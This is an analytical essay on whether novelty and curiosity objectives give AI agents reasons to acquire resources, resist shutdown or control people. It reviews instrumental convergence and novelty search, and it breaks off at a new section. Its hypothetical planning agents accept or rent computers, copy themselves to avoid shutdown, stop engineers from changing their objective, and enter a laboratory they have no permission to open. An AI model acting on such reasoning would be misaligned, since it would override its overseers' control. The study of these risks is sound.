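# Do novelty-maximising objectives push agents toward resource acquisition and power?

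## What a novelty objective is and what counts as seeking power

A novelty objective is a score that rises when a system produces something different from what came before. Such scores are common in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds and selects candidate solutions over many generations, and related ones appear in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They are mainly used for exploration, because a search that only ever moves closer to a fixed target can get stuck, and rewarding difference can free it. More recently, researchers have combined the idea with large language models, which have learned roughly what people find interesting from their training data. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in coding, scientific discovery and generating game worlds.

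A separate literature, mostly in AI safety, is about which goals would lead a capable AI system to gather resources, resist shutdown or take control away from people. Suppose a program produces only drawings of bridges, and its score depends only on how much each new drawing differs from the earlier ones. Both subjects bear on whether the program would have a reason to accept a second rack of computers if someone offered it.

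The program could simulate longer and odder bridges with more computing power, which suggests that it does. But the score doesn't count computers, and a program that only draws may have no way to accept an offer. The answer depends on what the score measures and how the program chooses what to do next.

### The novelty search score

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave a simple way of turning newness into a number. Their algorithm, novelty search, drops the usual measure of progress towards a goal and scores each output by how thinly earlier outputs are spread around it:

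ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new output, μ₁ is the earlier output nearest to it, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on up to μₖ. The score is the mean distance from x to these k neighbours. The experimenter chooses k by trial and error and picks the distance measure, dist, to suit the domain. The neighbours come from the current population and from the archive, a permanent store of past outputs that were highly novel when they appeared. A new output enters the archive if its score exceeds a set threshold.

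For the bridge program, suppose that the distance between two drawings is the difference in span, that k is 2, and that the archive holds three bridges of 10, 12 and 20 metres, ignoring the current population. A new drawing of a 14-metre bridge is 2 metres from its nearest neighbour and 4 from the next, so it scores 3. A 30-metre bridge is 10 and 18 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 14. With a threshold of 6, only the 30-metre bridge enters the archive. If the program then draws the same 30-metre bridge again, the distances are 0 and 10 and the score is 5. The drawing is no better or worse than before, but its score has fallen by nearly two thirds because the archive already contains that bridge.

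The formula doesn't reward a bridge for standing up, but quality can still appear as a by-product. Lehman and Stanley describe how this might happen with a simulated two-legged robot. The first robots fall over, and each new way of falling earns a high score. Once a few ways of falling are in the archive, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new, and eventually it has to walk. Lehman and Stanley claim more generally that searching for new behaviours leads towards complex ones, because there are only so many simple ones.

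They also argue that the search need not wander forever, because physics and the robot's body limit what it can do, however many different neural networks might control it. A system's reachable set is the set of outputs it can produce with its present means. For the bridge program, this set includes every drawing that its software and computers can produce, and a second rack of computers might enlarge it.

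### Open-endedness, for an observer

Novelty search gives a system something to maximise, whereas open-endedness is a property of a stream of outputs, relative to an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines it using an observer who has seen a system's outputs up to time t and tries to predict the output at a later time T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs meet two conditions.

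- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any moment, then however far ahead one looks, a still harder output to predict comes later.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the history the observer has seen, the better the prediction of any given later output.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows uniform static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, there is nothing left to learn, so it fails the novelty condition. The second switches to an arbitrary new channel at intervals. It may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

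Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but learn nothing, a student of aerospace engineering would find the designs surprising and learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand the designs without finding them new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, counts as open-ended for roughly a month of training. After that the novelty starts to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

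An open-ended system need not have a novelty objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from, but its training rewarded winning. A novelty objective also doesn't guarantee open-endedness. A bridge program that drew the same bridge ten metres longer each time would keep scoring under the span measure, but an engineer watching would soon be able to predict the next drawing.

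### Generators and planning agents

Two quite different programs could sit behind the bridge drawings, with the same novelty score in both.

One kind of novelty-maximiser is a generator, which proposes and selects outputs without planning how its acts will change the world. A generator that designs bridges alters some old drawings at random, scores the results, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. Novelty search works this way. Lehman and Stanley stress that the space of behaviours "cannot be explored purposefully", since nobody knows in advance how to reach its empty regions. If engineers plug in a second rack of computers, the generator runs more rounds and probably finds more new bridges. But no step in its loop compares the future with the rack to the future without it, so it never selects an act because that act would bring more computers.

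The other is a planning agent, which chooses acts by their predicted effect on its future score. Besides drawing, its options might include sending a message or accepting an offer. Omohundro (2009) describes this kind of system in *AGI-08 Talk*, where he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the system is built from.

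A planning agent's choices depend heavily on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts future score when deciding what to do. Suppose the bridge planner earns 3 points of novelty a day on its present machines and would earn 5 a day with the second rack, but installing the rack takes a full day, during which it produces no drawings.

| Horizon | Score if it declines the rack | Score if it accepts |
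|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 0 |
| 2 days | 6 | 5 |
| 3 days | 9 | 10 |

With a horizon of one or two days the planner turns the computers down. At three days or more it takes them, though the objective is the same throughout. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the daily score holds steady as the archive fills up, which it may not.)

A world-state goal is one whose fulfilment depends on how the world outside the system is arranged. "A 30-metre bridge stands across this river" is a clear example, because a program can't fulfil it just by producing drawings. "The next drawing is unlike those in the archive" is harder to classify, because the drawing and the archive are inside the program but also stored on a physical disk that needs electricity. Omohundro discusses a similar ambiguity in a chess-playing robot with an internal counter of games won. The robot can raise the counter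 without playing chess, which fulfils its goal if the goal is to maximise the counter, but not if the goal is to win actual games in the world.

A single system can also contain both a generator and planning agents, because a generator's outputs may be agents. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the experimenter hopes for, the pressure that drives the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. Their main example is biological evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction without planning. It nonetheless produced humans, who plan and whose desires are only loosely tied to reproduction, as their use of birth control shows. If the bridge program bred software designers instead of drawings, some of those designers might plan even though the breeding process did not. Sheth and colleagues have a similar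 idea in mind when they write that open-ended AI has no fixed objective and yet may develop "intrinsic drives". They are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, which have tools and memory and can act on, for example, a user's email inbox. Such an agent has far more ways to affect its own future score than a program that mutates drawings.

### Power and instrumental convergence

The standard argument that AI systems would seek power starts from the observation that some things are useful for nearly any purpose. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his example, a chess-playing robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. It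 also gathers space, time, energy and matter, because more of them makes almost any goal easier to reach. Unless its goal includes other people's interests, it has no reason to avoid harming them in the process.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The thesis holds that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

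Power is the ability to achieve many different goals from the present position, and the convergent goals on these lists are mostly ways of keeping or increasing it. Resource acquisition, the most tangible of them, means gaining compute, energy, money, materials or access beyond what the agent was given. Empowerment is a narrower notion that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect its own later observations. In the formal model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), extra resources never hurt an agent with goals about the state of the world, because they only add to the actions it can take.

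The thesis has conditions. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. He also allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't acquire resources easily, or whose rivals have already taken them. But even an agent with a modest final goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could gather resources indefinitely to keep checking its count, provided that checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

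"Power-seeking" covers at least three kinds of conduct, and they can come apart:

- Staying in operation. The bridge planner delays a shutdown, or copies itself to another machine, so that it can go on drawing.
- Gaining resources. It accepts the second rack, or rents a third with money that nobody gave it for the purpose.
- Gaining control over other agents. It keeps its engineers from changing the distance measure, or manoeuvres them into working for it.

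A planner could take every computer on offer and still let its engineers switch it off, while another might resist shutdown but have no use for a larger machine. Control over others is more serious for people than either of these behaviours, but expecting it requires further premises, because other agents have to be either an obstacle or a useful means. Bostrom provides such premises. He argues that an agent with an unbounded goal would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, and that humans might be such threats and are certainly made of usable matter. Evidence that a novelty-driven system takes extra compute is therefore not yet evidence that it would disempower anyone.

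### The two positions

On one view, a novelty objective gives a system an especially strong reason to seek power. Each output loses its value once it enters the archive, and a fixed stock of means can produce only a limited number of sufficiently different outputs. To keep scoring, the system must therefore keep expanding the set of outputs it can reach. Resources expand that set, survival gives the system time to use it, and control over others removes limits on it.

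On the opposing view, the standard argument does not apply to open-ended generators, because it concerns agents with goals about the state of the world. A generator only compares outputs with other outputs, so it has no instrumental reason to pursue computers, survival or obedient engineers. The bridge program would draw more bridges if someone installed the second rack, but no part of it acts to get the rack installed.

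## Two arguments that a novelty seeker needs ever more resources

The view that novelty-seeking leads to power-seeking starts from the worry that a system with fixed means will run out of new things to produce. This is the exhaustion argument, and it has five steps:

1. An output is new only once. After it enters the archive, producing it again earns less, or nothing.
2. With fixed means, a system has a finite reachable set.
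3. To keep scoring, the system must therefore enlarge that set sooner or later.
4. A larger set requires more resources, and control over whatever limits the system's access to them.
5. A planning agent foresees this, and starts gathering resources and control before its outputs run out.

The throughput argument is that more computing power produces more new outputs per day. If novelty scores add up over time, a planning agent has a reason to get more computing power even if new outputs never run out.

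The last step of both arguments applies only to an agent that plans, and a generator does not plan. Several of the earlier steps are also weaker than they seem, even for a planning agent.

### From complexity to resources

The exhaustion argument began with the claim that simple behaviours run out, so only complex ones are left to find. Lehman and Stanley (2008) first made this claim in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their example was a maze robot, which has to learn to get past the walls once it has run into them in every way it can. *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley's slides about a website where people bred pictures, adds that more novelty requires accumulating information.

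Neither source argues that the search would need more computers, energy or money. Complexity here is a property of the behaviour and the neural network that produces it. The networks could become more complex because Lehman and Stanley evolved them with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over generations. Getting from complexity to resources requires another premise, such as that complex outputs take more resources to find or compute. This is often true (a suspension bridge takes longer to simulate than a plank), but the experiments that Lehman and Stanley published in 2011 contain a small counterexample.

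In the maze experiments, a simulated robot had a fixed time to travel from a start to a goal, past dead ends that led close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which networks to breed from. One rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no earlier robot had, and a control rewarded them at random. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

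| Maze | Novelty search | Reward for nearness to the goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

They also bred controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk. Over 50 runs, controllers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for controllers bred to go as far as possible. The best controller from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one bred for distance travelled 6.8 metres.

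So the search for newness did produce competence where walls or gravity ruled out the easy ways of being different. It didn't produce larger networks than the alternative. In the medium maze, the successful networks from novelty search had about 25 connections on average, against 67 for those bred to approach the goal. For the walkers the figures were 88 and 273. Lehman and Stanley took this as a sign that novelty search climbs towards complexity more efficiently. It also means that the better walkers had the smaller networks, so a demand for more complex behaviour isn't automatically a demand for a bigger machine. (These networks are tiny, and their size was probably not the main cost of the experiments, so not much more than that follows.)

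The search did need more computing as it went on, because the program compares each new output with an archive that keeps growing. Lehman and Stanley tried limiting the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest once the archive was full. With this limit, the search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs and took about as many evaluations as before.

Limiting the archive also weakens step 1, because an output that has dropped out of the record can count as new again. If the bridge program's archive held only its last 1,000 drawings, the program could cycle through the same 1,001 drawings forever, and each would count as new when its turn came. *BR-NS* (2021) describes such cycling as a fault that a badly chosen archive limit can cause, since it keeps the search away from new areas. It is a fault for the experimenter, but a system built only to maximise its score could use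 it to keep scoring with fixed resources. Step 1 is more secure when the record is permanent. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), which used novelty search to find behaviours for groups of robots, describes the usual effect, in which solutions that score well early are less novel in later generations, so the algorithm has to test others.

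### How long a finite set lasts

Step 2 is true of any computer with a fixed memory, because the memory has only finitely many states. But the limit may be too far off to matter.

Take a device with n switches, each either on or off, and let an output be one setting of all the switches. There are 2ⁿ possible outputs. If the device shows a new one every second, it lasts this long:

| Switches | Possible outputs | Time until they run out |
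|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 136 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | over 36 billion years |

Sixty switches hold less information than eight letters of plain text. An agent controlling them would have no reason, over any practical planning horizon, to prepare for running out of new settings. A device that went through a billion settings a second would use them all in about 36 years, but adding 30 switches would restore the original 36 billion years.

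Even where exhaustion is close, a few more resources can delay it for a long time. Each extra switch doubles the time. A device with 20 switches lasts about 12 days, and adding 12 more makes it last over a century, which is more than 3,000 times as long. The resources needed grow only with the logarithm of the time to be filled, so the need to delay exhaustion is not a reason to take everything available.

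All of this assumes that every setting counts as new, even if it differs from an earlier one by a single switch. If an output counts only when it differs from every earlier one in at least 32 of the 60 switches, then at most 16 outputs can ever count, and the device runs out in 16 seconds. To see why, let M be the number of outputs in the archive. Any one switch can differ in at most M²/4 pairs of outputs, which happens when half of them have it on and half have it off. Sixty switches therefore provide at most 15M² differences in total. Each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs must have at least 32 differences, which makes at least 16M(M − 1) in total. So 16M(M − 1) can't exceed 15M², which means that M can't exceed 16.

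Exhaustion now binds hard, and a little more equipment is worth a lot: under the same rule, 64 switches have room for 128 outputs. But that depends on the rule staying fixed at 32 switches. If it demanded the same proportion of however many switches there were, the limit would still be 16 with a million switches. In that case step 4 fails, because a larger reachable set would not bring any more reward. (Whether it would bring more empowerment is a separate matter.)

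The archive threshold in novelty search works in a similar way. Suppose the bridge program can draw any span from 10 to 100 metres, and its archive already holds ten bridges, one at each multiple of 10. Any further drawing either repeats an archived span or falls between two that are 10 metres apart, so its average distance from its two nearest neighbours is always 5 metres. With a threshold of 6 metres, nothing more can enter the archive, even though infinitely many spans remain undrawn.

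However, the program can keep earning 5 points a drawing for as long as it runs. It would need a larger set only to earn more than that, so step 3 is too strong for this measure. Real novelty searches also keep going in a confined space. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that practical agents and environments often limit which behaviours are reachable. In its experiments within such limits, the search spread widely and evenly over the space and then kept moving, because the set of outputs used for comparison kept changing.

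How soon a novelty seeker runs out of new outputs therefore depends partly on how finely the experimenter measures them. Lehman and Stanley varied this in the hard maze by laying a grid over it and treating robots that finished in the same square as identical. A four-by-four grid allowed only 16 outputs. Novelty search still solved the maze, but it needed about three times as many evaluations as with exact positions. The effect was small for all finer grids.

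### When the space has no edge

A novelty seeker can't exhaust an unbounded space, because there is always somewhere further to go. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search's success rate fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. The robots could now wander into the empty area outside, where leaving in a slightly different direction from earlier robots was enough to be new and took no skill at getting round walls.

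This is a problem for the exhaustion argument. Simple behaviours never ran out in the open maze, so there was little pressure on the search to find complex ones. That pressure comes from confinement, and it may never arise where there is always another easy way to be different. Noise can be an even easier source of novelty, depending on the measure. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge a milder version of the problem in the enclosed maze. Long after a robot has reached the goal, the search can keep producing robots that stop at very slightly different points, which they admit is underwhelming to watch.

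*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) later reported the same difficulty, that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposed having people steer the breeding.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, found a different problem. He ran a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with 50 trials of 500 generations for each version, and tracked how well the archive covered the space and how tightly it was packed. In his main example, coverage stopped improving even though the space was unlimited, and the search kept adding points among those it already had. He argues that as an archive grows, its outer edge becomes a smaller share of the whole, so fewer new candidates start from places where they could reach unexplored parts of the space. He suggests favouring parents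 near the edge. The algorithm was simple and took small random steps, so the result may not carry over to richer systems. But it shows that a shortage of new outputs can come from a poor search method, in which case the method is the first thing to fix.

*BEACON* (2024) describes an alternative score that rewards moving outwards more directly. It measures how far an output lies outside the region already explored, so an output that fills a gap within that region scores zero. If the bridge archive ran from 10 to 20 metres, a 15-metre bridge would score zero, and only a bridge shorter than 10 metres or longer than 20 would score more. A bounded space would run out quickly under this score, because no new output could score above zero once the explored region reached the boundary, so the score fits the exhaustion argument better than the usual measure does.

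Other work has dealt with unbounded spaces by changing how the search stores and compares its outputs. Some algorithms look for outputs that are both varied and good, and place them on a map whose edges the user must fix beforehand. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces*, let the map expand as the search found more. On a maze task, the expanding versions did at least as well as the fixed ones. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, dropped the map and scored each candidate by its distance from better-performing ones. They report better results than existing methods on standard tests. Neither change requires the search to acquire resources.

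Lehman and Stanley suggested adding minimal criteria, so that a novel output counts only if it also meets some basic requirement. They took the idea from nature, where organisms live in vastly different ways but must all reproduce to continue their lineages. In the open maze, the requirement might be to finish inside the original outline. For the bridge program, it might be that the bridge could carry a lorry. The program could then no longer score by drawing ever longer lines, because a bridge made of any given material collapses beyond a certain span.

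A minimal criterion makes novelty search useful in a vast space by making acceptable outputs scarce again, which strengthens the exhaustion argument. Once the easy bridges are in the archive, the next new one takes better engineering and probably a longer simulation. The argument is therefore more worrying for the systems people most want, whose outputs must be both new and good, than for a program that is rewarded for any difference.

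### The throughput argument

Suppose a planning agent produces 10 new outputs a day, each worth one point. It can stop producing for five days to install more computers, and then produce 20 a day. Over a horizon of H days, it earns 10H points if it declines and 20(H − 5) if it invests. The two totals are equal at 10 days, and over longer horizons investing earns more.

Instead of a sharp horizon, the agent might use a discount factor γ, which makes each day's outputs count γ times as much as the previous day's. Declining is then worth 10/(1 − γ) and investing is worth 20γ⁵/(1 − γ). The agent invests if γ⁵ is greater than 1/2, meaning that an output five days from now is worth more than half as much as an output today. This requires γ to be above about 0.87.

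If the same offer is always open, the agent should keep accepting it for most of the time it has. With a horizon of 30 days, the totals are:

| Doublings | Days left to produce | Outputs per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| 3 | 15 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 5 | 320 | 1,600 |

Under the best plan, the agent spends at least 20 of the 30 days acquiring computers. A long horizon and a steady price are enough to produce this plan, which looks a lot like the behaviour people worry about.

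This result depends heavily on each doubling taking the same amount of time. If each took twice as long as the one before (5 days, then 10, then 20), the agent would stop after two, with a total of 600. Real offers may also come with a fee or a risk of being caught taking something that belongs to others.

The value of each output may also fall. *EvoGens* (2026), a system that evolves scientific ideas over several rounds, shows something like this. The novelty of its ideas levelled off after the first round, while their diversity kept rising, but by less each round. Good new ideas may have been getting scarce, or the method may just have stopped searching widely. Either way, running it for twice as long would probably not have doubled the gain.

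Diminishing returns don't necessarily change the agent's choice, though. Suppose the total score grows with the square root of the number of outputs. Over 20 days, investing yields 300 outputs instead of 200, but raises the score by only 22%, rather than 50%. The break-even point is still 10 days, because more outputs still mean a higher score. But the agent has less to gain from investing, so a smaller fee or risk would deter it.

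A set that actually runs out has a larger effect. Suppose that only 100 new outputs are left within reach, and that faster computers don't add to them. If the agent declines the offer, it produces all 100 in 10 days. If it invests, it is idle for five days and produces all 100 in the next five. Investing gains it nothing, and with any discounting it loses. So the throughput argument works best when new outputs are plentiful, while the exhaustion argument works only when they are scarce. Anyone who uses both arguments for the same system should say whether its new outputs are plentiful or scarce, or at what point they go from one to the other.

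### How much of this is special to novelty

The investment example doesn't depend on the outputs being new, so the table would be the same if they were paperclips or chess wins. The throughput argument applies to any score that adds up without limit over a long horizon. It is essentially the general argument for resource acquisition that Omohundro made with his chess robot.

It doesn't apply to every novelty objective, either. An agent scored on the average novelty of its drawings gains nothing merely by drawing faster, and its score may fall as the archive fills up. An agent rewarded for at most ten new drawings a day has no use for a machine that makes twenty, except perhaps as insurance. Novelty search doesn't add up scores over time. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes the goal of pure novelty search as collecting novel solutions by maximising the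 novelty score, and each candidate is scored individually as it appears. Scores are added up only when a designer gives a planning agent novelty as a reward to accumulate.

The exhaustion argument is more specific to novelty seeking. Unlike a program that earns a point for every chess game it wins, a program that must produce something new each time can't succeed in the same way forever on the same computer. But the same limit applies to any score that counts each thing only once, such as the number of species catalogued or primes found.

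The example of the primes leads to a more realistic version of the argument. Primes never run out, but larger numbers take longer to test, so a fixed machine finds new ones more and more slowly. New outputs may often be like this, never running out but each taking more computing than the last. Suppose the first output takes one second of computing and each later one takes 1% more than the one before. A fixed machine would produce about 1,270 outputs in its first year and only about 230 in the next nine.

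An agent in this position would always be short of resources but would never reach a hard limit. To keep producing at its original rate, it would need its computing power to grow by 1% with every output, doubling about every 70 outputs, so it has a reason to want ever more. But each doubling would add only about 70 outputs over any long period, however much computing power the agent already had. Since each doubling also costs more than the last, an agent that had to pay for its computers, or give up anything else to get them, would at some point do better to stop adding more.

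## How the measure of novelty changes what the agent wants

The investment example gave every new output one point, whatever it was. Designers can choose among several measures of novelty, and their choice affects whether a planning agent has any use for more resources. This choice is also fairly separate from the rest of the agent's design. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework in which an agent can combine the same methods for learning and choosing actions with different motivations. We can therefore compare the measures by giving a single planner the same options each time and changing only the score.

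The outputs here are observations, meaning whatever the agent perceives after each step. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The agent has three options:

- Noise. A screen has 20 squares, and each turns black or white at random at every step, which makes 20 bits a step. The agent already knows that the squares are random.
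- A puzzle that takes 50 steps to master. Each step shows the agent a fact with four equally likely answers, worth 2 bits. After step 50 it can only go through the same positions again.
- A locked laboratory, which the agent has no permission to enter. Opening the door takes 60 steps, during which the agent sees only the door. After that, each step shows it a new experimental result worth 4 bits, and it won't run out of results.

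Suppose the agent picks one option and stays with it. The table gives its total score over 80 steps and then over 200.

| Measure | Noise | Puzzle | Laboratory | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, by situation | 16 / 27 | 71 / 139 | 34 / 154 | puzzle / laboratory |
| Visit counts, by exact image | 80 / 200 | 71 / 139 | 34 / 154 | noise / noise |
| Prediction error (bits) | 1,600 / 4,000 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 560 | noise / noise |
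| Information gain (bits) | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 560 | puzzle / laboratory |
| Compression progress (bits) | 0 / 0 | 70 / 70 | 56 / 392 | puzzle / laboratory |

### Visit counts

A count-based score gives the agent a smaller reward each time it returns to the same situation. A common version is r = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The reward is 1 on the first visit, about 0.71 on the second and 0.1 on the hundredth.

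Even if the agent and the world stay the same, the agent's incentives depend heavily on which situations count as the same. If watching the screen is one situation whatever the screen shows, the reward for it soon fades, and the agent has a reason to open the laboratory. If each of the about one million patterns of squares is a separate situation, nearly every step earns the full point, so the agent never has a reason to open the laboratory.

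*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different count-based score: minus the logarithm of the share of its time that the agent has spent in a situation. An agent that hardly discounts the future does best under this score by spreading its time evenly. With N situations, it then scores log₂N bits a step, and this rate never declines. With 100 situations, the rate is about 6.6 bits a step, and a laboratory that doubled the number of situations would raise it to 7.6. The agent therefore always has some reason to enlarge its world, though not a strong one.

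### Prediction error and the noisy television

Prediction error rewards the agent for being surprised. One formula is r = −log₂P(o), where P(o) is the probability the agent assigned to observation o before seeing it. The idea is that an agent predicts badly where it still has something to learn.

But a prediction can also fail because there is nothing to learn. This causes the noisy-television problem, in which an agent that seeks prediction errors settles in front of a screen of static, because the static surprises it at every step and practice never helps. In the table, noise scores higher than the laboratory over any horizon, because it yields 20 bits a step from the start and the laboratory never yields more than 4.

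Gruaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They put planning agents in 50 artificial mazes, each with 100 states and one room where actions had partly random results. Over 10,000 steps, agents seeking surprise came to spend much of their time in the random room, while agents rewarded by visit counts soon spread their time almost evenly.

The noisy television, which engineers treat as a defect, weakens the argument that the agent will seek resources. An agent that perceives only 20 black or white squares can't receive more than 20 bits of surprise per step on average if its predictions are well calibrated. The noise already supplies that much, so nothing else in the laboratory could raise the score. The agent still has a reason to keep itself and the screen running, and perhaps to get more sensors.

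### Information gain and compression progress

Information gain rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. Let w(ν) be the probability that the agent gives to a candidate description ν of its environment. Then

r = Σ w_after(ν) · log₂[w_after(ν) / w_before(ν)],

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If a step of the puzzle leaves one of four equally likely answers standing, the reward is log₂4, or 2 bits. Noise earns nothing, because the agent already knows that the squares are random and a new pattern doesn't change its mind about anything. The puzzle is the better choice up to a horizon of 85 steps, and the laboratory beyond that.

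The total that an agent can expect to gain can't exceed the uncertainty it starts with. In the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, the reward for information gain faded towards zero as the agents learned their mazes, and their behaviour drifted towards random choice. This matters for the exhaustion argument, which predicts that an agent will expand when nearby novelty runs out. An agent seeking information gain would do so only if it thought that there was more to learn elsewhere. Once it believed that it knew everything, it would have no reason to open another door, or to object to someone switching it off. (For an agent in the real world, that point could be a very long way off.)

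The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related measure, compression progress. The agent keeps its whole history h and a compressor, a program that stores the history in as few bits as it can. The reward is the number of bits that an improvement to the compressor saves:

r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h),

where C is the number of bits needed to store the history, including the compressor itself. Suppose that the puzzle's 100 bits look unrelated until step 50, when the agent spots a 30-bit rule that generates them all. It then earns 70 bits. The table assumes that the laboratory's results compress by the same proportion.

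An Oxford philosophy *lecture 2 handout* uses Schmidhuber's example of an agent facing a screen of white noise. The screen is rich in information in the classic sense, so it should fascinate an agent that simply consumes information, but it offers no compression progress because no compressor can shorten the signal. A telephone directory separates information gain from compression progress more clearly. Memorising it removes a great deal of uncertainty but allows hardly any compression progress if the numbers follow no pattern. An agent seeking compression progress would therefore skip many places that an agent seeking information gain would want to enter.

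### A language model as judge

The OMNI line of work, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune began in 2023, gives part of the judgement to a language model. Learning can be real but pointless, as when an agent learns to fetch two logs, then three, then four. OMNI therefore chooses training tasks roughly by the product

priority = learning progress × interest.

Learning progress is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. The language model takes the tasks the agent can already do as input and scores how interesting each remaining task is, with scores near one or near zero.

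Noise would score zero, since nobody gets better at watching it. The puzzle would score well until the agent had mastered it, after which the model would probably reject near-copies of it. The laboratory's score is hard to predict, because a model trained on human writing might rate a locked laboratory as very interesting or might reject breaking in as wrong, and the result could change with the wording of the task.

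OMNI doesn't reward the agent with the interest score. The agent trains on whatever tasks the system selects, so it has no direct reason to seek a high score from the judge. A planning agent that was rewarded with the score might find it easier to describe the old puzzle in an intriguing new way than to open any doors.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the first version, which needs no teacher and aims to explore its whole world optimally. One attraction of such an agent, as *AIXIjs* (2017) explains, is that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary reward signal. Knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed the candidate environments and their starting probabilities.

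The 2011 agent considers every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting probability of the environments consistent with history h, so it tries to rule out as much probability as it can by some future date. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments and two buttons. The first button does the same thing in all eight, so pressing it leaves ρ at 1. The agent presses the second button, which does something different in each environment, because one press reduces ρ to 1/8.

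This agent mistakes static for information. It believes that some program determines every square on the screen, so each pattern it sees seems to rule out an enormous number of programs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that the agent might watch a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with an agent that also considers environments containing real chance, and that maximises expected information gain. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the quantity in a convenient form:

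expected gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ).

Here ξ is the agent's prediction averaged over all the candidates, and KL measures in bits how far the prediction of one candidate ν is from that average. If every candidate makes the same prediction about the screen, each prediction equals the average and the gain is zero, however random the screen is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes the same contrast with the earlier, entropy-seeking agent, which noise distracts from telling environments apart.

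To see the difference in numbers, suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. It therefore gives heads a 70% chance on the first toss. That toss carries about 0.88 bits of surprise on average, but only about 0.15 bits of information about which coin it is. All the tosses together can provide at most 1 bit of that information on average, because there are only two equally likely possibilities to tell apart. The 2013 agent will lose interest in the coin, whereas an agent that seeks surprise could go on tossing it forever.

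### False observations

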